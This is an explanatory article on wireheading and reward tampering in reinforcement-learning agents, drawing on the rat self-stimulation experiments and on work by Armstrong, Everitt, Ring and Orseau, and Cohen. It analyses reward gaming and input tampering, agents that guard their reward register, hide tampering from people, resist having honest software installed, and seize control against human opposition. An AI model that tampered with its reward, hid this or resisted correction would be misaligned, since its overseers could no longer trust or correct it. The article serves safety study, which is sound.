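# Wireheading and reward hijacking between an agent's perception, reward and decision modules

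## What are the parts of an agent, and how can one overwrite another?

Wireheading occurs when an agent raises its reward signal by acting on the process that produces it, instead of doing what the designers meant to encourage. The idea goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now apply the word to machines that learn from a numerical reward. Wireheading is one of a wider class of faults in which one part of an agent takes over the work of another. For instance, the part that chooses actions may alter the reward, or the reward may distort what the agent perceives.

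### The modules of an agent

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program, called an agent, by reward. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a new observation and a number, the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it learns by trial and error to favour the actions that bring the largest total reward over time, including reward that arrives long after the action. The designers have to build both an agent that is good at gathering reward and the machinery that supplies it, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls the reward process.

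*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates several kinds of accident with a robot that cleans an office. The version here has a camera, a dirt detector that computes its reward, and a planner. The camera sends its pictures to a classifier, a learned program that labels each patch of floor as clean or dirty. The classifier is the robot's perception module, the part that turns sensory input into an estimate of the current state of the world. The dirt detector applies the reward function, which subtracts one point for each patch labelled dirty. It writes the result to a memory register, and the number in the register is the reward signal. This signal can differ from the reward that the designers intended. For example, if the classifier mistakes a coffee stain for a shadow, the robot loses no point for the stain.

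The remaining parts deal with the future. A world model predicts the results of an action, for example that a left turn leads to the kitchen, where there are usually crumbs. A value function is the robot's learned estimate of the total future reward from a state or a plan, so it can rate a long drive to the kitchen above staying put, even if the drive itself brings no reward. The decision module, also called the planner when it looks ahead, searches through possible actions and selects one. Simpler agents lack some of these parts, and many have no world model and just repeat actions that led to reward before.

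*Superintelligence and wireheading*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, divides an agent in a similar way and gives each module a letter. Module I interprets evidence and estimates the state of the world, S suggests actions or plans, P predicts their outcomes, V calculates how good those outcomes are, and D makes the final decision. I is thus the perception module, P is the world model, and S and D together form the decision module. V can be either a reward function applied to predicted states or a learned value function. In an agent that simply maximises expected value, D does little more than pick the option with the highest value. Armstrong offered the division as an illustration. He expected real systems to be messier and thought I and P would probably share many subroutines.

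Armstrong asked what happens when one module improves far more than the others. The module may break down. A predictor with a rough model of humans, given vastly more computing power, might start to detect humans everywhere and predict that rocks and waterfalls will answer questions. An agent with that predictor is useless, but none of its modules has taken over another. Armstrong worried more about a module that becomes excellent at its literal task and succeeds by changing other modules. A decision module whose task is to obtain high ratings from V could choose actions that rewire V, so he thought that even agents with goals about the real world might wirehead.

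### Who can write on whom

In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, reward comes from outside the agent, and no action can change the rule that computes it. But Amodei and colleagues point out that in a physical machine, even an abstract reward such as a board game score has to exist in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions can act on that hardware too. For example, the cleaning robot can reach its own lens with its arm, and its software may have permission to write to the reward register.

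Training can also overwrite a module. A learning rule adjusts the module's numerical weights, and the signal that drives the adjustment shapes what the module does. Modules can overwrite one another in several directions through action and training.

| What drives the change | What it overwrites | What happens in the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Decision module | Reward signal | The planner writes a huge number into the reward register |
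| Decision module | Input to the perception module | The planner hangs a cloth over the camera, and the detector counts no dirt |
| Reward signal | Perception module | Training by reward teaches the camera's classifier to label dirt as clean floor |
| Perception module | Decision module | The robot parks in front of a blank wall, where its input is easiest to predict |

A cloth over the lens doesn't change any of the robot's programs. The office stays dirty even though the classifier still labels whatever reaches it and the detector still counts the labels correctly.

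Retraining the classifier requires no action by the robot. Engineers would normally correct a classifier by comparing its labels with the true state of the floor. Suppose that, to avoid checking the floor, they let the reward signal train the classifier as well as the planner. Overlooking a stain avoids a one-point penalty, just as wiping it up does, so each round of training strengthens the weights that led to the oversight. The robot ends up with a false picture of the office, although its planner did not choose this.

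The blank wall is a different case. Armstrong suggested that S, P or I might influence the other modules so that the agent gathers more resources, which would improve their own estimates. A commenter on his post questioned this, since a perception module only has to solve an estimation problem and V would still evaluate any plan to acquire resources. The objection holds if V alone judges plans, but not if the designers let the perception module's own score, such as its prediction error, affect the choice of action. A robot built that way can lower its error faster by looking at a blank wall than by learning more about the office.

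### The rats behind the word

James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, discovered brain reward by accident. He meant to study a midbrain system that controls sleep, but one of his electrodes missed it. X-ray images suggested that the tip was in or near the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, though according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* nobody definitively verified its position. The experimenter gave the rat's brain a mild shock through this electrode whenever it went to corner A of a large box, and the rat kept going back to that corner.

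Olds at first put this down to curiosity, but further trials changed his mind, according to his own account, quoted in Thompson's *James Olds* (1999). The experimenters could steer the rat to almost any spot in the box by giving it a small shock for every step in the right direction. They then withheld food for 24 hours and placed the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. The current came on halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to run to that point and stopped there every time, without going on to the food.

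In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats control the electrical stimulation of their own brains. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. Over two consecutive days, the rats went through a three-hour acquisition period, in which pressing a lever sent current to the electrode, and a 30-minute extinction period, in which the lever did nothing. The experimenters scored the share of 30-second intervals with at least one press. They classed an electrode site as rewarding if the rats pressed more with the current on than off, punishing if they pressed less, and neutral if there was no difference. They found sites of all three kinds.

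The first rat in the lever box learned to press the lever in two to five minutes, then pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Thompson reports that Olds later recorded 2,000 responses an hour when the electrodes were in parts of the hypothalamus. Some critics argued that the current only set off a motor seizure. Olds replied in 1956 that rats learned mazes for brain stimulation in essentially the same way hungry rats learn them for food, which a seizure would not explain.

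Some retellings are grimmer than Olds's own account. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, writes that self-stimulation displaced all interest in sex, sleep, food and water and led to premature death. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of later work, confirms part of this, that rats choose the stimulation over food and water. But Olds did not report any deaths among his first animals, which stopped pressing soon after the current stopped.

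In the robot's terms, the lever gave the rat write access to its reward register. Experimenters ran the wire, and the rat learned by trial and error what the lever did, so the experiment shows that an animal will pursue a reward signal within reach, not that it can seek one out. According to Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), the comparison can be precise for reinforcement-learning agents, which have a reward signal to raise, but not for agents without one. Yampolskiy traces the word "wirehead" directly to these experiments, while Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) derives it from the novels of Larry Niven, whose addicts have wires in the pleasure centres of their brains.

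### Gaming, tampering and wireheading

Two short equations, simplified from the notation of Everitt and colleagues, show where the reward process can fail:

o = O(s; φ)

r = R(o; θ)

Here s is the real state of the office, and φ is the condition of the channel that reports on it, such as whether a lens is clear. The observation o reaches the reward program, which has settings θ and produces the reward signal r. The designers hope that r will rise only when s improves, but it can also rise because the robot finds a bad state that the program overrates, or because θ or φ changes.

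Reward gaming exploits a flaw in the rule without changing θ or φ. Suppose the designers switch to giving the robot one point for each mess it cleans up. The robot can keep earning points by repeatedly tipping over a waste basket and sweeping up the contents, even though its camera and detector work perfectly.

Reward-function tampering changes θ, or changes the output r directly. The robot might edit the detector's program so that every floor scores full marks. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent tampers when it influences the reward function by breaking a condition under which the designers expect that function to match their intentions. Typically, the conditions are that the agent leaves alone both the source code and the human feedback that trains the function. A robot can therefore tamper without editing anything. Amodei and colleagues imagine one that hides when people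 are around so that they cannot tell it about new types of mess. If those reports train the detector, hiding prevents it from learning to recognize the new types.

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, did something close to this. It could change its own heuristics and goals as it searched for interesting discoveries. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat as saying that he found the program idle some mornings. Overnight it had changed its rules of judgement to rate making no errors as highly as making productive discoveries, and it then met the new standard by doing nothing. In another case, a rule arose that searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of their proposers, which earned it a very high rating.

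Input tampering changes φ, as when the robot covers its lens or drags a rug over a stain. The rug is harder to classify because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore look at the relationship between the observation and the features that matter for the task, in this case the dirt. Some variation in that relationship is harmless, as when the robot turns its head, but input tampering pushes it outside the range the designers intended.

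Gaming and input tampering are hard to separate even in their paper, which excludes gaming from reward tampering in its introduction but later classes input tampering as a type of gaming. A workable test is whether the detector's output is accurate. The count of dirty patches is wrong in the rug example but right in the waste basket example, where the designers chose a poor thing to reward. The designers can fix the waste basket problem by writing a better rule, but that helps little if the robot can rewrite the rule.

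Authors draw the border of "wireheading" in different places:

- Amodei and colleagues use it for an agent that tampers with the physical implementation of its reward and so assigns itself high reward "by fiat". They treat "reward hacking", which includes gaming, as the more general problem.
- Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a chess-playing agent that modifies its sensors to report maximum reward. In the 2021 paper they and their co-authors associate the word with changes to the reward program or its output, and discuss false inputs separately.
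- *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post, keeps it for direct tampering with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, such as setting the reward register. A commenter there would use one word for tampering with the inputs, the function and the signal, on the ground that a single design deals with them all.
- Yampolskiy casts the net widest. He counts counterfeit money and cheating in exams as human examples, and calls sensory illusion "indirect wireheading".

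The most useful definition of wireheading for a modular agent is an intermediate one. It includes any interference with the process that produces reward, from the camera to the register, but excludes gaming.

Lenat's remedy for Eurisko was to put the reward function's code where the program could not modify it. Module separation generalizes this precaution by requiring that each module change only in response to its own proper input, such as prediction error for perception, and never because the change would benefit another module. The claim that a system must keep its modules separate to be a coherent agent at all is much stronger than this engineering advice. It implies that a robot whose reward retrains its classifier would no longer have beliefs and goals in the ordinary sense.

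## Why would an agent that seeks reward take control of its own inputs?

An agent that maximises reward picks whichever action it expects to bring the most reward, even if that action changes the agent's own inputs. Ring and Orseau (2011) formalised this argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They described a hypothetical device, the delusion box, that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them, and worked out which kinds of agent would use it.

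According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had similarly argued earlier that an agent called AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users tried to teach it through rewards. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement-learning agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it is useful for asking what an agent would do if nothing limited its intelligence. Ring and Orseau modelled their own agents on it.

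### How the delusion box works

Ring and Orseau split the agent's environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world proper, which responds to actions and produces a true observation, written oᵉ. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. It applies a function d to the true observation, and the agent receives only the result:

o = d(oᵉ)

The agent itself writes d. Each of its actions has two components:

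a = (d, aᵉ)

The inner environment receives aᵉ as usual, and the box runs the program d at that step. The box initially runs the identity function, which passes every observation through unchanged.

The cleaning robot would have a delusion box if its software could edit its own video feed. In a single step, it could drive forward and have the video driver replace the next frame with an image of a spotless floor. In the earlier notation, the box lets the agent choose φ, the condition of the channel that carries information about the world.

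Ring and Orseau simplified the argument with two assumptions. The first is that the inner environment cannot read the program in the box. The second is that the agent, which does not know at first that its actions have two components, has already explored enough to consider a box as probable as the argument requires. Their results therefore describe what an agent does after it has found the box, but not how long it would take to find one.

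*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this kind, includes an agent that moves around a grid in which one tile lets it modify its own sensors. Once it does so, every observation carries the largest reward the program can handle, about 10¹⁶. This example illustrates the argument but is not independent evidence for it, since the designers put the tile there for that purpose.

### Four agents and one box

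Ring and Orseau compared four agents that all pick the action with the highest expected utility. Each agent assigns a prior weight ρ(q) to every program q that might be its environment. A history h is the record of all actions and observations so far, and ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that could have produced it. The agents differ in the utility u(h) they assign to a history and in how they weigh the future.

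| Agent | What gives it utility | In symbols | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation | u(h) = r | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal, which it can reach only once | u(h) = 1 when g(o₁, …, oₜ) = 1, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | A correct prediction of its next observation | u(h) = 1 if the prediction is right, otherwise 0 | Yes |
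| Knowledge-seeking | A history that few environments could have produced | u(h) = −ρ(h) | Not consistently |

Each observation the reward-seeking agent receives consists of a reward between 0 and 1 and other information about the world. The agent programs the box to replace the reward with 1 and can leave the other information unchanged, so its decision module takes over the reward signal while its perception module continues to work. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, but point out that the agent, unlike a human addict, keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

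The goal-seeking agent has to falsify much more. Its goal is a condition on what it observes, and the value of reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. Suppose the cleaning robot's goal is to see three clean rooms, which would take ten steps of real work, while the box can show it three clean rooms in three steps. If P is the robot's probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻³, and honest work is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The robot uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or a little under 1%. The box offers no advantage if the real route is equally short. When the robot does use the box, false pictures replace the real ones, so it can no longer see the rooms.

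A prediction-seeking agent also loses contact with its environment. Every wrong prediction rules out at least half, by weight, of the environments that the agent still considers possible, so it makes about −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it can predict its environment, where ρ(q) is that environment's prior weight. If the prior weight is one in a million, the agent makes about 20 errors. The true environment is one of many that contain a delusion box, and together these have more weight than any one of them. The agent therefore needs fewer errors to conclude that it has a box than to learn how the world behaves. It then programs the box to output something predictable and stops making errors. The robot that parks in front of a blank wall makes its inputs predictable in much the same way, without a box.

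The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that it cannot predict, because they rule out the most environments. It chooses its actions based on what it will know at one fixed future time. If it uses the box to replace its inputs with the output of a program it wrote, those inputs are compatible with every environment that contains a box. They could teach the agent that it has a box, but not which of those environments it is in. Real observations can rule out more of them, so the agent has a reason to leave the box alone most of the time.

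This result depends on specific assumptions. Ring and Orseau argued for it in the case of an ideal agent that already knows its environment, and said only that they expected the learning version to behave similarly. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the conditions that the agent cannot predict the environment and that the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability, because such noise would surprise the agent endlessly.

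Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objected that the agent's utility function and its treatment of time are very specialized. He wanted a remedy that would work for many kinds of agent. A knowledge-seeking robot, for example, would have no reason to clean an office unless it learned something from it.

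### How sure must the reward-seeking agent be?

The argument for the reward-seeking agent gives a definite threshold. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists but the agent does not use it.

Suppose first that the agent tries to use the box. If the box exists, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. If there is no box, the worst that can happen is a reward of 0. The value of trying is therefore at least

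P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P

Now suppose the agent does not try. If the box exists, the agent receives r. If there is no box, the best it can hope for is 1. The value of not trying is therefore at most

P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The agent will certainly use the box when the first value exceeds the second:

P > 1 − P(1 − r)

P(2 − r) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. A robot that earns half the maximum reward by honest cleaning will switch to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. With r = 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A robot that does well at its job needs stronger evidence before it switches, but the threshold is below 1 for any r below 1. Hibbard notes that exploration can bring P as close to 1 as the agent needs.

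These figures are upper limits, because the derivation assumes the worst outcome for trying the box in a world without one and the best outcome for not trying. Suppose instead that the robot expects r from honest work whether or not a box exists. If it would lose all its reward after a failed attempt, the threshold drops to P > r, which gives 0.5 and 0.9 in the two examples. If it would lose nothing, any probability above zero is enough. This last case is quite realistic for software, where a command to a missing device often has no effect.

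The derivation leaves out the dangers of using the box, such as people switching the robot off. Ring and Orseau treat that case separately and argue that the agent then behaves like one whose only aim is to survive. They also consider a Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. They note that it would not avoid the box. The proof requirement does not prevent this, because using the box does increase the agent's utility as its designers defined it.

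Ring and Orseau deliberately call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", rather than calling them theorems and proofs. Hibbard likewise says that the arguments are not complete proofs, although they look formal. The argument about the reward-seeking agent is the closest to a proof because it follows from two simple bounds. It also does not depend on AIXI's particular weighting of environments.

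### Can an agent learn what its reward stands for?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent cannot rule out by observation that it is being rewarded for the sending of the reward itself. Suppose people send a large reward because something about the world pleases them, and they leave the agent to work out what it was. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that". This argument addresses a possible objection to Ring and Orseau. A sceptic could object that they built the outcome into the utility function by making the agent value a number, which it will then fake, and that a better agent might learn to value what the number stands for, such as a clean office.

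Their main example is a magic box, which has nothing to do with the delusion box. Cohen explains it in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is, and by assumption the number is always correct. The designers point a camera at the display, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect that reward. It can explain its past rewards in two ways:

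- On the distal model, the reward equals the number that the box displays.
- On the proximal model, the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

Both models fit the past perfectly because the number on the box and the number the camera sees have always been the same. The agent can test the models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 0.9, the agent receives a reward of 0.9, which contradicts the distal model. The proximal model fits the result of this test and any similar one, because every reward has to pass through the camera. According to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the agent then tries to maximise the number its camera sees and to protect the camera from anything that might interfere.

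Improving the reward rule fixes reward gaming but would not help here, because the magic box already applies a perfect rule. The problem comes from the physical equipment that carries the box's output to the agent. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully.

### The six assumptions

The argument is about agents that plan over a long period in a world they have to learn about. It rests on six assumptions, which Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* goes through one by one. In simpler words, they are:

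1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It does not begin with a strong bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models against each other cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why some feat is impossible, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve it.
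6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to the proximal model. The other two concern whether it could then take enough control of the world to secure its reward against human opposition. Cohen gave rough odds that each assumption would fail, and deliberately made them generous to optimists. He thought the assumption of rational planning was the most likely to fail, giving a 40% chance that at least 40% of very advanced agents would not plan rationally. But he gave only a 10% chance that every such agent would break at least one of the six assumptions by luck rather than by design.

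**Bias against the proximal model.** Cohen himself gives a counterexample to assumption 3. A chess program that has only ever seen chessboards can explain its reward simply as the result of winning. The proximal model has to describe a planet, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records the result. Under AIXI's weighting, each extra bit in a program's description halves its prior weight, so a model that needs 30 more bits starts out about a billion times less likely. The chess program would never test it. Cohen replies that most economically useful work takes place in the real world. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers needs few extra bits to describe the ones that deliver its reward.

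One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested using this bias as a safeguard. The designers could hold paper in front of the camera during training and press a button to tell the agent that the resulting rewards do not count. Cohen answered that the proximal model can accommodate this correction with an exception, so that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. But the exception makes the model slightly more complicated, and he thought it worth investigating whether enough such corrections could make an agent reject it.

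**The price of a test.** How strong the bias has to be depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose that the agent now earns r per step, that the paper test costs it one unit of reward, and that knowing the proximal model is true would let it earn 1 per step for the remaining m steps. If it gives the proximal model a probability p, the test is worthwhile when

p × m × (1 − r) > 1

With r = 0.5, p must exceed 0.4 when five steps are left, but only two in a million when a million steps are left. Cohen therefore considers short-sighted agents, which care only about the next few rewards, a plausible way around the argument, though he expects that many developers will still want long-term planners.

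In his essay, Cohen also acknowledges a gap in assumption 4, since the test must be possible as well as low in cost. An agent that knows it has stopped receiving reward can no longer compare the two models. Cohen treats this as a test of infinite cost, which keeps the argument valid but means it doesn't apply to such agents. An agent like this would hedge by putting a 1 in front of the camera and guarding it, while also devoting vast resources to raising the number on the box. Cohen doubts that many developers will give up continued learning without a good reason.

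**Rational planning.** Cohen has designed a theoretical agent that breaks assumption 2. It keeps several models that fit its past observations and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst outcome. A plan without precedent, such as covering the camera, looks bad under at least one model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids it. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce rational experimenters unless designers make a special effort to prevent it.

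In the interview, a host objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is very hard, and he wrote in his essay that he does not expect an AI with only human ability to manage it. A long-term planner too weak to resist people also has good reason to leave its camera alone, or at least to hide any tampering, because they would switch it off if they caught it.

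### Does a trained agent want reward at all?

The most basic dispute is over assumption 1. The interviewers raised it through Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*. On this view, reward is a tool for shaping an agent during training, and the finished agent need not care about reward or even know that it exists. One host compared training to dog breeding. If a breeder breeds from whichever of ten puppies is best at a task, later generations get better at it, but the dogs never learn that they were selected. Similarly, a cleaning robot trained by reward might end up caring about clean floors, or about the movement of its brush.

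Cohen concedes that a chess program can collect reward at a superhuman rate just by trying to win. But he also considers an agent that is repeatedly placed in unfamiliar video games and allowed to play each one 50 times. To succeed, it would have to watch the score to find out what the game rewards, test its guesses, and act on the best one. In his view, that amounts to deliberately maximising reward, and an agent with this skill would use it elsewhere too. He agrees with his critics that an agent will probably consider the distal model, but thinks they are wrong to infer that it will consider no other.

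Most people do not try to maximise the dopamine in their brains, and natural selection has not made them care about their number of descendants. Both facts seem to support the critics. Cohen replies that people are born with many drives they did not learn from reward, so their indifference to dopamine is weak evidence about a machine that learns its goals from reward. He also calls natural selection slow and inefficient. It can act only on what actually happens, and sperm banks are too recent to have affected human instincts. A training algorithm with a good world model could simulate a world with sperm banks and weed out any behaviour that fails to take advantage of them.

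The video-game example shows that a versatile agent must treat reward as evidence of success, but not that the agent will come to prefer the evidence to the success. Someone who wants to be good at a game watches the score closely but may not want to edit it. Similarly, Hibbard says he avoids becoming addicted to methamphetamine because he can foresee that addiction would stop him from valuing his health and family, and he judges that future by his current values.

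Cohen's argument is therefore strongest for an agent whose goal can always be changed by the rewards it receives. When the paper test refutes the distal model, this agent changes its goal. An agent that training has left with a fixed goal of clean floors could run the same test, correctly conclude that its reward comes from the camera, and go back to cleaning. Ring and Orseau's threshold would not apply to it either, because its utility is no longer the number r.

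## What is left of an agent's behaviour once its reward is at the maximum or without bound?

Suppose the cleaning robot does pursue reward for its own sake and has taken control of its reward register. What it does next depends on how high the number can go. If the reward has a maximum, the robot soon reaches it and can then gain more only by staying in control for longer. If there is no maximum, a single reward can become so large that nothing else affects the robot's choices.

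### Reward at its ceiling

Let the maximum be 1 per step. The robot receives 1 at every step while it controls the register, and 0 forever after it loses control, for instance because someone resets the register. It values a reward that arrives one step later at 99% of an immediate one, so its discount factor γ is 0.99. At each step it has a probability q of losing control. The total value of its future is

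V = 1 + γ(1 − q) + γ²(1 − q)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − q))

With a 1% risk per step, V = 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 1/0.0199, or about 50.

With a 0.1% risk per step, V = 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) = 1/0.01099, or about 91.

Cutting the risk adds about 41 units of reward, even though the reward at each step cannot rise any further. A wireheaded agent therefore need not become passive. A robot that can plan has good reason to lock the door and guard its power supply, even if it must give up some reward to do so. Suppose it had to go without reward for 20 steps while it built a barrier, with the risk still at 1%. The plan would be worth 0.9801²⁰ × 91, or about 61, compared with 50 without the barrier. If the barrier took 30 steps, it would no longer be worthwhile. The robot may not have to give up any reward, because a program can hold the register at 1 while the wheels and arm do other work.

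Further precautions bring smaller gains. Reducing the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% adds about 8 units, and removing it adds only one more. But these figures depend heavily on how much the robot discounts future reward. With γ = 0.9999, the reduction from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the total from about 909 to about 5,000. With γ = 0.5, even the reduction from 1% to 0.1% adds less than 1% to the total.

The robot might also keep cleaning. If people inspect its software only when they find dirt, clean floors make them less likely to discover the tampering. A clean office would then be poor evidence that the robot had left its register alone.

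### When a reward-seeker acts like a survival agent

Ring and Orseau give a more formal argument that an agent with maximal reward will try to protect itself. They place the agent's code inside an environment that can read and rewrite it, while an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. They define a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is the same as at the start and 0 otherwise.

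They compare this agent with a reward-seeking agent that has a delusion box, the device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. The comparison holds under these conditions:

- The agent's code has only two possible forms. One is the original, and the other is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
- The agent can falsify its reward and still receive accurate information about the world.
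- The agent already knows how its environment works, and it acts optimally.

While the original code is running, the agent sets its reward to 1, because any lower reward would be suboptimal. If the simpleton replaces that code, the reward drops to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, and the survival agent's utility follows the same rule. Since both agents look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

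A survival agent has some reason to explore, because understanding its surroundings helps it avoid danger. But Ring and Orseau show that it will stop exploring in some environments. They imagine an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it cannot find out whether the danger has passed.

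Ring and Orseau believe that real reward-seeking agents could behave in the same way "under reasonable circumstances", and they expect a learning agent to approach this behaviour over time. The weak point of their argument is the simpleton, which they designed to bring the reward down to 0. A reward-seeking agent protects its code only to keep its reward, so it would lose nothing if the new code also kept the reward at 1, while a survival agent would still resist the change. This difference matters little if the robot's developers want to install an honest version of its software, because that version would release the register.

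An agent with a fixed goal about its observations faces a harder choice if it has to falsify everything it sees, because it cannot watch for danger while using the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first find or create a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. A knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, which it needs to choose well, but it gains no utility from remaining intact if it learns nothing new.

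### Very large and infinite rewards

The *AIXIjs* demonstration shows what can happen when the maximum reward is extremely high. An agent that plans six steps ahead searches a grid for a dispenser, a tile that sometimes gives an ordinary reward. Another tile raises every reward to about 10¹⁶. The agent explores normally until that tile is within six steps, then abandons the search and goes straight there. Afterwards it loses interest in doing anything useful because, in the thesis's words, "every action is bliss". Nobody in the grid can undo the change, so this agent doesn't need the robot's precautions.

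Suppose the dispenser gives a reward of 100. A single reward of 10¹⁶ is 100 trillion times as large, so even a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the other tile has an expected value of at least 10 million. Discounting does little to weaken this incentive. With γ = 0.99, which the thesis uses in another experiment, a reward of 10¹⁶ that is 3,200 steps away is still worth more than a reward of 100 now.

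The figure of 10¹⁶ comes from JavaScript, the language of the demonstration, which can represent every whole number exactly only up to roughly that size. If an agent adds up several rewards that large, adding 1 to the total may leave it unchanged, so ordinary rewards can disappear from the sum.

A very large finite reward still lets the agent rank its plans. It prefers a 90% chance of reaching the tile to a 50% chance. A truly infinite reward removes this ranking, because

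p × ∞ = ∞ for every probability p above 0

Suppose the robot can reach an infinite reward with a probability of 90% by driving straight to it, or with a probability of one in a trillion by spinning in place until a fault happens to deliver it. Both plans have infinite expected value, so they tie. Discounting cannot separate them, since any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite. Almost every plan has some chance of success, so almost all of them tie. If a plan also carries a risk of infinite loss, its expected value is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of infinite happiness in heaven justifies belief in God, has the same problem, because tossing a coin to decide whether to believe also has infinite expected value.

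The agent's behaviour then depends on how it breaks ties. Ring and Orseau's agents take whichever tied action comes first in dictionary order. If several plans had infinite value, such an agent would choose between them based on how its designers had labelled the actions. The designers could instead tell it to maximise the probability of infinite reward and to consider ordinary rewards only when the probabilities are equal. This restores a ranking, but the agent would give up any amount of ordinary reward for the slightest increase in that probability.

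An agent's total reward can be infinite even if each reward is finite. A reward of 1 per step forever, with no discounting and no risk of loss, adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 0.5 per step. An agent that compares only these totals has no reason to prefer the first.

### A drug whose value keeps rising

A learned value can also grow without limit while the reward stays small. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built a model of drug addiction on this idea. It uses temporal-difference learning, in which an agent compares what it expected with what it got. The difference, δ, is called the prediction error. In simplified form, with no discounting,

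δ = R + V(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + ηδ

Here R is the reward, V is the learned value of a state and η is the learning rate. If a lever brings food worth 1 and nothing follows, V for the lever rises towards 1. The error then approaches zero and learning stops. Dopamine neurons similarly fire when an animal receives a surprising reward but not when a cue has already predicted it, so many researchers think that brief bursts of dopamine carry the prediction error.

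Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine directly, whatever the animal expected. Redish represented this effect with an extra term, D, and did not let the error fall below it:

δ = max(R + V(next) − V(now) + D, D)

His simulations used R = 1 and D = 0.025. The table applies these numbers to a lever that starts with no value, with an illustrative learning rate of 0.5.

| Times rewarded | Error with food | Value with food | Error with drug | Value with drug |
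|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.025 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.513 | 0.769 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.256 | 0.897 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.032 | 1.009 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.992 | 0.025 | 1.021 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 2.184 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 13.434 |

From the seventh dose onwards, each dose adds 0.0125 to the value of the lever. The value keeps growing because Redish set a minimum on the error. If the drug only added 0.025 to the error each time, the value would settle at 1.025, and the drug would act like slightly better food. In the cleaning robot, the equivalent fault would corrupt the signal that trains the value function but leave the camera and dirt detector working properly.

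The drug's value is still finite after any number of doses, so a large enough alternative reward could outweigh it. Redish's simulated agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to its value. With the figures in the table, it would choose the drug over food 69% of the time after 100 doses and 93% of the time after 1,000. When Redish made each option more costly, the agent chose both the drug and the natural reward less often, but its drug use fell only about half as steeply.

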